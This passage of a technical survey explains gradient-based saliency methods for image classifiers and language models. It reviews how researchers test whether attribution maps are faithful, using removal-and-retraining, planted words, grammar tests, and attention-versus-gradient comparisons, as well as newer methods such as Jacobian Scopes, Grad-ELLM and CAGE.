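Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis about why score maps nevertheless look meaningful, that each score doubles as a rough model of its class's images, can be stated exactly. If all classes are equally common, one can define the probability density of an image x given class c as

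p(x | c) = exp(S_c(x)) / constant

Bayes' rule then recovers the usual softmax probabilities. Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes the constant, so ∇ log p(x | c) = ∇S_c(x). The score gradient therefore points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class under this implicit model. Adding g changes which images are typical under the model but not how it distinguishes the classes. If the implicit model roughly matches real photographs, its gradients should follow the shapes of real objects.

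They tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training term that brought its implicit model closer to the real distribution of images, a second had a term that pushed it further away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then synthesised images of each class by gradient ascent and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised them.

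| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Synthesised images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit model closer to real images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit model further from real images | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Gradient maps were also clearest for the second and fourth networks and noisiest for the third. These results support the idea that a better implicit model gives more orderly gradients, but they are weaker evidence that this is why ordinary networks have orderly gradients. The ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, so it wasn't a good model of photographs. Penalizing large gradients worked at least as well without explicitly training the implicit model, and smoothness alone may explain much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training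 would align the implicit model with real images.

They advise against using score gradients to explain how a classifier tells classes apart. Researchers have also shown experimentally that altering a trained model can make its gradients misleading while keeping its predictions accurate.

### Adding a constant to every input

Different numbers can represent the same photograph. For example, some software stores brightness as values from 0 to 1, and some from −1 to 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on this choice if the network makes the same predictions either way.

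Suppose a first-layer unit computes wᵀx + b, and someone adds a constant vector m to every input. Changing the bias to b − wᵀm compensates exactly:

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

Everything after the first layer stays the same, and so does the gradient with respect to the input. Kindermans and colleagues tested several methods on a pair of such networks, which classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks.

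Gradient times input gave different maps for the two input ranges. With values from 0 to 1, the black background is 0, so only the digit can have non-zero scores. With values from −1 to 0, the white strokes are 0, so only the background can. Integrated gradients also gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, but it gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, because the value of black shifts along with the input. When the same checkerboard image was added to every input in place of the uniform shift, the checkerboard appeared in the map even with the black baseline. SmoothGrad was exactly as stable as the method whose maps it averaged.

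These failures come from the baseline, since integrated gradients would give the same scores if the researcher also added m to the baseline. They still matter in practice because a zero baseline can represent black in one program and white in another. As with the randomisation test, passing this test doesn't make a map a good explanation, and guided backpropagation passes it.

### Large changes between nearly identical images

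Plain gradients do much worse when the image changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images that would alter their saliency maps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces three examples. The changes were barely visible and the predicted labels stayed the same, but the maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT shifted to parts of the image that a person wouldn't consider relevant.

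Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how each first derivative changes as the inputs change. For a small change δ,

∇S(x + δ) ≈ ∇S(x) + Hδ

If the Hessian H has large entries, a small input change δ can change the gradient a lot while barely affecting the score. Take S(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x2 + 200·x1·x2. At (0, 0) the gradient is (3, 1), so the first pixel is brighter in the saliency map. Raising x1 by 0.02, about five steps of brightness on an ordinary screen, raises the score by only 0.06 but changes the gradient to (3, 5), which makes the second pixel brighter in the map.

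In a ReLU network, the gradient of the class score changes only in jumps, but the softmax makes a probability or a loss curve between the jumps as well. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) proves that including this curvature makes little difference to an explanation when there are many classes and the network is almost certain of its prediction. At low confidence, the difference can be large. The proof concerns only the curvature at the image itself, so the gradient could still jump a short distance away.

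The experimenters searched for image changes that would alter the maps, so the results don't show how often ordinary variation between photographs would alter them. The derivatives are correct for both images, but the two maps give unrelated explanations of why the network gave the images the same label. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite evidence that replacing ReLUs with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, makes maps harder to manipulate, although the maps then describe a slightly different network.

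## Do the highest-scoring pixels and words drive the prediction?

A saliency map can change with a network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. To test whether it marks the right ones, researchers either remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how the prediction changes, or build a model that they already know relies on certain inputs. Both approaches measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on.

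Plausibility, or agreement with human judgement, is separate from faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured both for three language models that judged how two sentences relate logically. They measured plausibility as the overlap between the highest-scoring words and the words that annotators had marked as reasons. This overlap had almost no correlation with faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value for every model), although with a few hundred examples per model they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14.

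### Removing words

Two measures of faithfulness are common for text. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, and a smaller fall is better. According to Basu and Chakraborty, a 2020 benchmark called ERASER made both measures standard.

In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The first two values below are theirs and the third is made up.

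| Text | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase | 0.78 | |
| "gorgeous seductive" | 0.72 | 0.06 (sufficiency) |
| "a witty movie" | 0.70 | 0.08 (comprehensiveness) |

The two words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction, but removing them would barely change it, because "witty" supports the same prediction. An explanation can therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

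A more serious objection is that an input with missing parts is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this effect can be large. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there.

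### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute importance scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the scores had identified informative pixels. They first checked the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which would wrongly suggest that this worst possible ranking was a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs.

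They then applied it to ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and trained five networks for every setting. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
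| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

Removing the pixels with the largest gradients reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identify important pixels no better than random guessing.

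For first-derivative saliency this conclusion is too harsh, because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient. The 10% of pixels that remained were those with the most negative derivatives, and the score may be highly sensitive to them. In a companion experiment that kept only the 10% with the most positive derivatives, accuracy on Birdsnap was 57.5%, close to the 56.1% for the most negative ones and far above the 37.2% for a random 10%. The other two collections show the same pattern. Both ends of the ranking thus contain more information than random pixels do. When they squared the gradients, which ranks pixels by magnitude as a saliency map does, the result was slightly better than random.

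Squaring the gradients of 15 noisy copies before averaging them worked far better, but Hooker and colleagues didn't determine why. They noticed that this method removed whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing bird, so maps that cover connected areas do better on the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found further signs of this on small photographs. The two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

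A retrained network may also use different information from the original, as in the cosmology experiment. Ross and colleagues' network relied on a grey square, so a faithful map marks the square. If the test images had matching squares too, a new network trained without the squares would learn to recognize the digits instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, so the map would appear to have failed even though it was faithful.

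*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts the test to text. The procedure masks some of the highest-scoring tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores for the remaining tokens, and repeats. Recomputing the scores helps with redundant words, because "witty" may get a high score only once "gorgeous" and "seductive" are masked. The paper tests four importance measures on eight datasets, using LSTMs with attention and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so the results don't support a single ranking of methods.

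*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the retraining. It trains the model on partly masked texts from the start, so that masked input is familiar, and then masks the test texts step by step, recomputing the scores each time. The test is run on the same model that makes the predictions, but the result applies only to models trained this way.

### Do gradients mark the part of the image that matters?

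Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the image test so that it compares the two ends of the ranking directly. They rank pixels by the magnitude of the gradient and compute

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

Each accuracy comes from a newly trained network. A positive value means that pixels with large gradients are more informative than pixels with small ones. A random ranking gives zero on average.

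They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on four image collections. Adversarially trained networks had consistently positive values. Gradients of ordinary networks sometimes failed the test badly, although those of a fully connected network trained on house numbers passed at every k.

Since real photographs aren't labeled with the features a network uses, Shah and colleagues also built the BlockMNIST dataset. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless pattern in every image. The gradients highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks but only the digit in adversarially trained ones.

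Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. This can happen with a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same for every image. The classifier needs weights in both halves because the digit can be in either, so its map always marks both. Shah and colleagues proved that leakage also occurs in networks with one very wide hidden layer, on a simplified version of the dataset.

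The gradient at the meaningless block may still measure sensitivity correctly, because drawing part of a digit there could change the score. It is misleading only when used to identify which block determined this prediction. The experiment also gives a better reason than cleaner appearance to prefer the gradients of adversarially trained networks.

### Planting words that the model must use

For text, Bastings and colleagues trained models to rely on words that they had chosen. They took two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, and added copies of existing examples with artificial words inserted. Those words determined the label according to one of three rules:

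- A single word gives the label.
- A word gives the label only if a second word is also present.
- Two words are present, and their order gives the label.

The team checked that the models had learned the rules by testing them on texts in which only the inserted words predicted the label. The models got at least 99.7% right. Models trained without the inserted words got 50%, which is chance.

The team then measured what share of the inserted words each method ranked at the top. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of dataset and rule. LIME hides random words in many copies of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

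| Word score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Plain mean of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the gradient norm, which takes one backward pass, did better than LIME with 3,000 forward passes. For the LSTM, the dot product was usually better than the norm, which typically found only one of the two words in the two-word rules. Replacing the zero baseline in integrated gradients with the embedding of BERT's mask token raised the method's score from 0.44 to 0.65.

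Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm works well on BERT because the model's residual (skip) connections make gradients less noisy. This doesn't explain why the dot product failed on the same gradients. It may have failed because it estimates the effect of replacing a word with the zero vector, whereas in this task the label changes when one inserted word is swapped for another. The norm suits this task well because it measures sensitivity to changes in the word.

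The test's correct answers are unusually reliable, but it covers only simple rules about single words, and each result comes from one trained model. It also shows that a poor choice of word score can easily make gradients look useless. In a similar experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the planted word only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to scoring words by the plain mean.

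### Testing language models with grammar

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) used grammar to determine which words should score higher when a model predicts the next word. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next word might be "are". The plural noun "companies" is a cue for a plural verb, while "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors, which could lead the model to predict "is" instead. The highest-scoring cue should score above the highest-scoring attractor if the model predicts a plural verb, and below it if the model predicts a singular one.

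The choice of "are" also depends on the verb's meaning. To exclude such influences, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural. For pronouns, they used a last layer that predicts only gender. The table shows how often plain gradients passed the test. Guessing would pass about half the time.

| Test | LSTM, dot product | LSTM, norm | Transformer, dot product | Transformer, norm |
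|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, natural text | 45% | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| Verbs, constructed sentences | 30% | 64% | 72% | 67% |
| Pronouns, natural text | 29% | 46% | 67% | 51% |
| Pronouns, constructed sentences | 40% | 68% | 78% | 48% |

The norm did better on the LSTM in all four tests, and the dot product did better on the Transformer in three. Bastings and colleagues found roughly the opposite, in that the norm did better on BERT, which is also a Transformer.

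Part of the reason is that this test depends on the sign of the score, while finding a planted word does not. An attractor that pushes strongly towards the wrong verb should get a large negative score, but a norm makes it large and positive. This explains why the norm looks worse here on the Transformer, but not why it won on the LSTM. The dot product did worse than guessing on the LSTM, which suggests that its signs were often wrong. The two studies also used different kinds of LSTM. Bastings and colleagues' LSTM reads a whole text in both directions to classify it, while Ding and Koehn's reads only the preceding words.

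SmoothGrad removed most of the dot product's errors. The smoothed dot product passed 78% to 98% of the tests on the LSTM and 84% to 99% on the Transformer. Smoothing did not help the norm in the same way. As with the translation models of Ding and colleagues, the method's weakness was its use of the plain gradient at a single point.

Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility, because a model can predict the right verb for the wrong reason. On one test sentence, a smaller Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three gradient methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The methods may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on that noun.

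They tested faithfulness separately by making changes that shouldn't affect how the model makes its prediction. For example, the scores should stay similar when "the nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "the woman bought the boy a gift because", or when the model is replaced by a smaller one trained to imitate it. For the Transformer's plain gradients, the correlations were 0.37–0.55 after changing words and 0.10–0.29 between models. SmoothGrad raised them to 0.60–0.78 and 0.57–0.69, but it did not consistently help on the LSTM.

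Low correlations are a reason to doubt the explanations, although the smaller model may have learned to make the same predictions in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change. High correlations are little evidence that the explanations are faithful, since a method that scored words only by their position would be perfectly stable.

### Gradients against attention

Many language models already compute attention weights, so researchers often present them as explanations. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), finding that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. The first finding uses gradients as the standard, but the poor correlation alone doesn't show which measure is wrong.

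Bastings and Filippova argued that people who want to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, because a gradient reflects the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step inside it. This is a good argument about what the two quantities represent, but the planted-word results show that a gradient can still rank the inputs poorly. Atanasova and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation across text-classification tasks and model architectures, and found that gradient-based methods did best overall. Their criteria included agreement with human annotations, so the overall result reflects more than faithfulness.

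Basu and Chakraborty compared attention and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and two Llama 3 models. They kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, then did the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The win rate is the share of random selections that preserved the prediction less well than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50% is chance.

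The table shows average win rates when they removed tokens by deleting them.

| Task | Llama 3.2, attention | Llama 3.2, gradient | Qwen 2.5, attention | Qwen 2.5, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, short text | 53.2% | 42.4% | 68.4% | 55.4% |
| Sentiment, long text | 71.3% | 68.6% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| News topic | 56.0% | 44.2% | 62.2% | 55.1% |

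Across the seven models, gradients scored below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and attention did in 4. Some of these results, such as 49.6%, are practically the same as chance, but others are clear failures. For the "gorgeous, witty, seductive" review, the gradient in Llama 3.1 selected "a" and none of the adjectives, and every random selection did better.

Basu and Chakraborty then replaced the unselected tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. This keeps the text at its normal length, though the new tokens can also influence the prediction. For Llama 3.2 on the task of identifying the relation between two sentences, the win rate of attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while that of gradients stayed almost the same, at 83.4%, so gradients went from slightly behind attention to far ahead. Attention usually had higher win rates with deletion on short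 texts and with replacement on long ones.

Results in six other languages were just as mixed. For LFM2, gradients did better than attention in French (73.4% against 59.6%), but for Mistral they did much worse in Arabic (39.9% against 72.6%). Comparisons between languages are unreliable because each language had its own dataset. For example, GPT-2's win rate for French was 15.8% on original French reviews but 37.6% on reviews translated from English.

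The study's evidence about gradients is limited in two ways. Basu and Chakraborty don't specify how they reduced each token's gradient to one score, and the planted-word test shows that this choice can determine the result. Some of the models also performed poorly. On the sentence-relation task, GPT-2's win rate for gradients was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three prompts, but its accuracy was only 31% to 34%, about the same as guessing among three answers. A model that answers wrongly can still rely on particular words, but people rarely need an explanation of a model that can't do the task.

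### Why the rankings disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the change that a test makes. One measure, infidelity, adds a small random change δ to the input and compares the effect that the scores a predict with the actual effect:

(Σ_i δ_i·a_i − [f(x) − f(x − δ)])²

Lower values are better, and for small enough changes the gradient is close to ideal by definition. In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0. This correctly predicts that a small change has no effect, but not that the output falls from 1 to 0 when x is set to 0. Integrated gradients use the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2. This gives the correct fall when x is set to 0, but wrongly predicts that a small change at x = 2 would alter the output.

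An explanation method can also get a good (low) infidelity score when the model isn't useful. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that infidelity stayed low for integrated gradients after they randomised BERT's weights.

The choice of replacement for a removed word can affect test results as much as the explanation does. In a small comparison using GPT-2 and short reviews, Basu and Chakraborty measured a win rate of 52.8% for gradients when they deleted words, but 22.0% when they replaced them with a placeholder for unknown words. Such placeholders don't normally appear in the input of models like GPT-2, so the lower figure probably reflects how the model handles unfamiliar input.

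The ranking of methods also depends on the text. When Basu and Chakraborty tested BERT, gradients preserved the least of the prediction on short reviews (0.39, against 0.62 for LIME) and the most on long ones (0.52, against 0.18). Bastings and colleagues had found nearly every planted word, in both short and long reviews, when they applied the gradient norm to BERT. But a planted word determines the label by itself, and a method that finds it can still choose badly among the words of an ordinary review, where ten may each contribute a little.

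## How are gradients used to explain models that generate text?

A classifier makes one prediction per text, whereas a model that generates text makes one per token. It scores every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 predictions, each with its own gradient and each a choice among tens of thousands of tokens. The last prediction depends on the prompt and the 199 tokens the model has already written.

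Picking a token is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it. Software therefore treats the finished text as fixed. For each generated token, it differentiates the model's output for that token with respect to the embeddings of all the tokens before it. This gives a table with one row per generated token and one column per earlier token, whether it came from the prompt or the model.

### Choosing what to differentiate

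Write z_a for the score of token a and p_a for its probability. There are four common choices.

| Quantity | Its gradient |
|---|---|
| Score of one token, z_a | ∇z_a |
| Log-probability, log p_a | ∇z_a − Σ_k p_k∇z_k |
| Difference from an alternative, z_a − z_b | ∇z_a − ∇z_b |
| Log-probability of a whole answer | The sum of the log-probability gradients of its tokens |

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed explaining the difference between the model's scores for the predicted token and an alternative. In their example, GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually gives the highest saliency to the last token, here "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking".

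The table shows how the contrast can change which word stands out. The numbers are made-up gradient-times-input scores. The log-probability column assumes the three verbs are the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Log-probability of "barking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
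| dog | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| from | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

"From" raises the scores of "barking", "crying" and "walking" almost equally, so it dominates the score for "barking" but has little effect on the contrasts. "Dog" separates "barking" from "crying", and "stop" separates it from "walking". The log-probability also removes most of the effect of "from", because it compares "barking" with the average of the likely candidates, but it mixes the two contrasts. As in a classifier, the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero as the model becomes certain.

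Subtracting two tokens' signed scores gives the score for their contrast, as in the table, but this doesn't work for norms. If the gradients for two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have an L1 norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0. The gradient of the contrast is (1, −1), which has an L1 norm of 2.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) on 12 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical feature. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" is the evidence for "themselves" over "herself". Overall, contrastive scores matched the grammatical evidence better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word. The test suits contrastive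 scores particularly well because each pair isolates the feature that the evidence determines, and it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

One backward pass on the summed log-probability of the answer's tokens gives a single saliency map of the prompt for the whole answer. Answer tokens to which the model gave a probability near 1 contribute little to this map, so a few less probable ones can dominate it.

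### Jacobian Scopes

A contrastive explanation requires choosing an alternative, which is awkward when many continuations are acceptable. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose a family of gradient scores, two of which need no target token.

A language model turns the text into a final vector y, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the scores, z = Wy. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in W. The Jacobian J_t contains the derivative of every entry of y with respect to every entry of input token t's embedding. Computing all of it would take one backward pass per entry of y. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v and compute

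influence of token t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

This is the L2 norm of the gradient of vᵀy, with v held fixed. One backward pass computes this norm for every token in the text. The three variants differ only in v.

| Variant | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The target token's row of W | The target token's score |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change in y alters the probabilities most | The whole distribution over next tokens |
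| Temperature Scope | y divided by its own length | The model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the plain input gradient reduced by the L2 norm, so it is first-derivative saliency under another name.

Fisher Scope starts from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't go lower, so its first derivative there is zero and a map of it would be blank. For small changes it grows with the square of the change in y, at a rate given by the matrix

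F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of F, the direction in which F is largest. If only two tokens a and b are possible, F reduces to p_a·p_b·(w_a − w_b)(w_a − w_b)ᵀ, where w_a and w_b are their rows of W. The direction is then w_a − w_b, and Fisher Scope ranks words exactly as the gradient norm of z_a − z_b does, without anyone having to specify which two tokens to contrast.

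Temperature Scope uses the fact that lengthening y multiplies all the scores by the same factor. For example, doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for series of numbers. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, the map highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one.

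The cost is small. In one translation example on a workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word of a story depends on distant context, and 1,000 from a set of German talks with English translations. The table summarises the fall over the three levels (larger is better) for the larger of their two models from each family.

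| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient (Semantic Scope) | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
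| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.78 | 0.99 |

Every gradient method clearly beat random removal. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, plain gradients did better than gradient times input in six and worse in the other six. Gradient times input here means the norm of the element-wise product, which discards signs, so the result doesn't apply to the signed dot product.

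Liu and colleagues report that their new scores significantly outperformed established methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. They compared the best Scope score with the best established method in each combination, choosing both from the same results, which favours whichever side has more variants that do well by chance. The gains were also modest, at most 0.16. More interestingly, scores computed without information about the correct token found the words it depended on about as well as scores computed for that token.

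### Controlling how much text remains

Removing a fixed share of tokens ignores the size of their scores. An alternative is to keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and set it to zero otherwise. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words and plain gradients about 21, so random scores appeared to preserve the prediction better (0.132 against 0.087).

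Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.36 and leaves their order unchanged. Each method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan average the results over values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, both for keeping high-scoring words (sufficiency) and for removing them (comprehensiveness).

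They also introduce a method called Grad-ELLM. In each attention layer, a token i sends a vector v_i with a weight λ_i. Grad-ELLM multiplies these by the gradient w of the next token's score with respect to the layer's attention output:

H_i = max(0, λ_i·(w·v_i))

The method then combines the results from several layers. It sets λ_i to a rescaled similarity between tokens instead of the usual attention weight, which tends to concentrate on very few tokens. It estimates contribution inside the network, whereas gradient times input estimates it at the embeddings.

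The table gives averages over three classification datasets and two in which the model writes freely. Higher is better throughout.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Sufficiency, Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
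| Gradient times input | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Attention | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Plain gradients beat random scores on sufficiency in all three models but hardly differed from them on comprehensiveness, except in Llama 8B. On short film reviews, random scores did better on comprehensiveness in every model. Methods generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept or removed.

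Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama 8B comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values are several times larger than elsewhere. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and attention 0.57. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, an advantage plain gradients did not have. Grad-ELLM is faster, though, taking 0.32 seconds per film review on Llama 8B, compared with 0.63 for plain gradients and 6.45 for integrated gradients.

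### Following influence through earlier output

If a model works out an intermediate result and then uses it, the final answer may be sensitive to that result but hardly at all to the prompt. Adding up each generated token's scores for the prompt misses the prompt's indirect influence through the intermediate result. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, which chains together scores from any existing attribution method.

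CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each generated token's remaining scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. These shares are the weights of a graph whose edges run from earlier tokens to later ones. The influence of a prompt token on the answer is the sum over all paths between them, with the weights multiplied along each path. If A is the matrix of weights, the total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

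Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the model writes one intermediate step before its answer. The first sentence has a 0.3 share of the influence on the step, and the second has 0.7. The shares of direct influence on the answer are 0.2 for the first sentence, 0 for the second, and 0.8 for the step. Including influence through the step, the first sentence's total share is 0.2 + 0.8·0.3 = 0.44 and the second's is 0.8·0.7 = 0.56. The second sentence therefore has more influence on the answer overall, even though it has no direct influence.

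Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, scoring whole sentences. They did not test plain gradients or gradient times input, so the closest evidence is their results for integrated gradients. On questions that require several steps, they deleted sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where lower is better. Chaining lowered this area from 0.474 to 0.412 for Llama 8B and from 0.395 to 0.361 for Qwen 8B.

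In arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, they also measured the share of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal part of the total score. For integrated gradients, chaining raised this share from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smaller Llama model but lowered it from 0.16 to 0.15 on the larger one. Uneven scores can lower the share even if the model relies on one relevant sentence more than another.

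Chaining improved every deletion result in the main experiments for all five attribution methods, but it did not make up for a weak starting method. On arithmetic with Llama 8B, integrated gradients with chaining scored 0.412, which is worse than the 0.285 for replacing each sentence and measuring the effect without chaining.

The construction also makes strong assumptions. A sentence that counts against the answer looks irrelevant, because its negative score becomes zero. Since the shares must add up to 1, the graph attributes each token entirely to the preceding text, even if the model produced it mostly from what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

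### Does sensitivity predict the effect of removing a token?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that gradients measure the wrong thing. People usually want to know what would happen if a token were absent, which is a large change, while a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal one. The gradient can approximate the effect of removing the token only if the model is nearly linear over that whole change. Ordinary training does not encourage such linearity, and users have no easy way to check for it.

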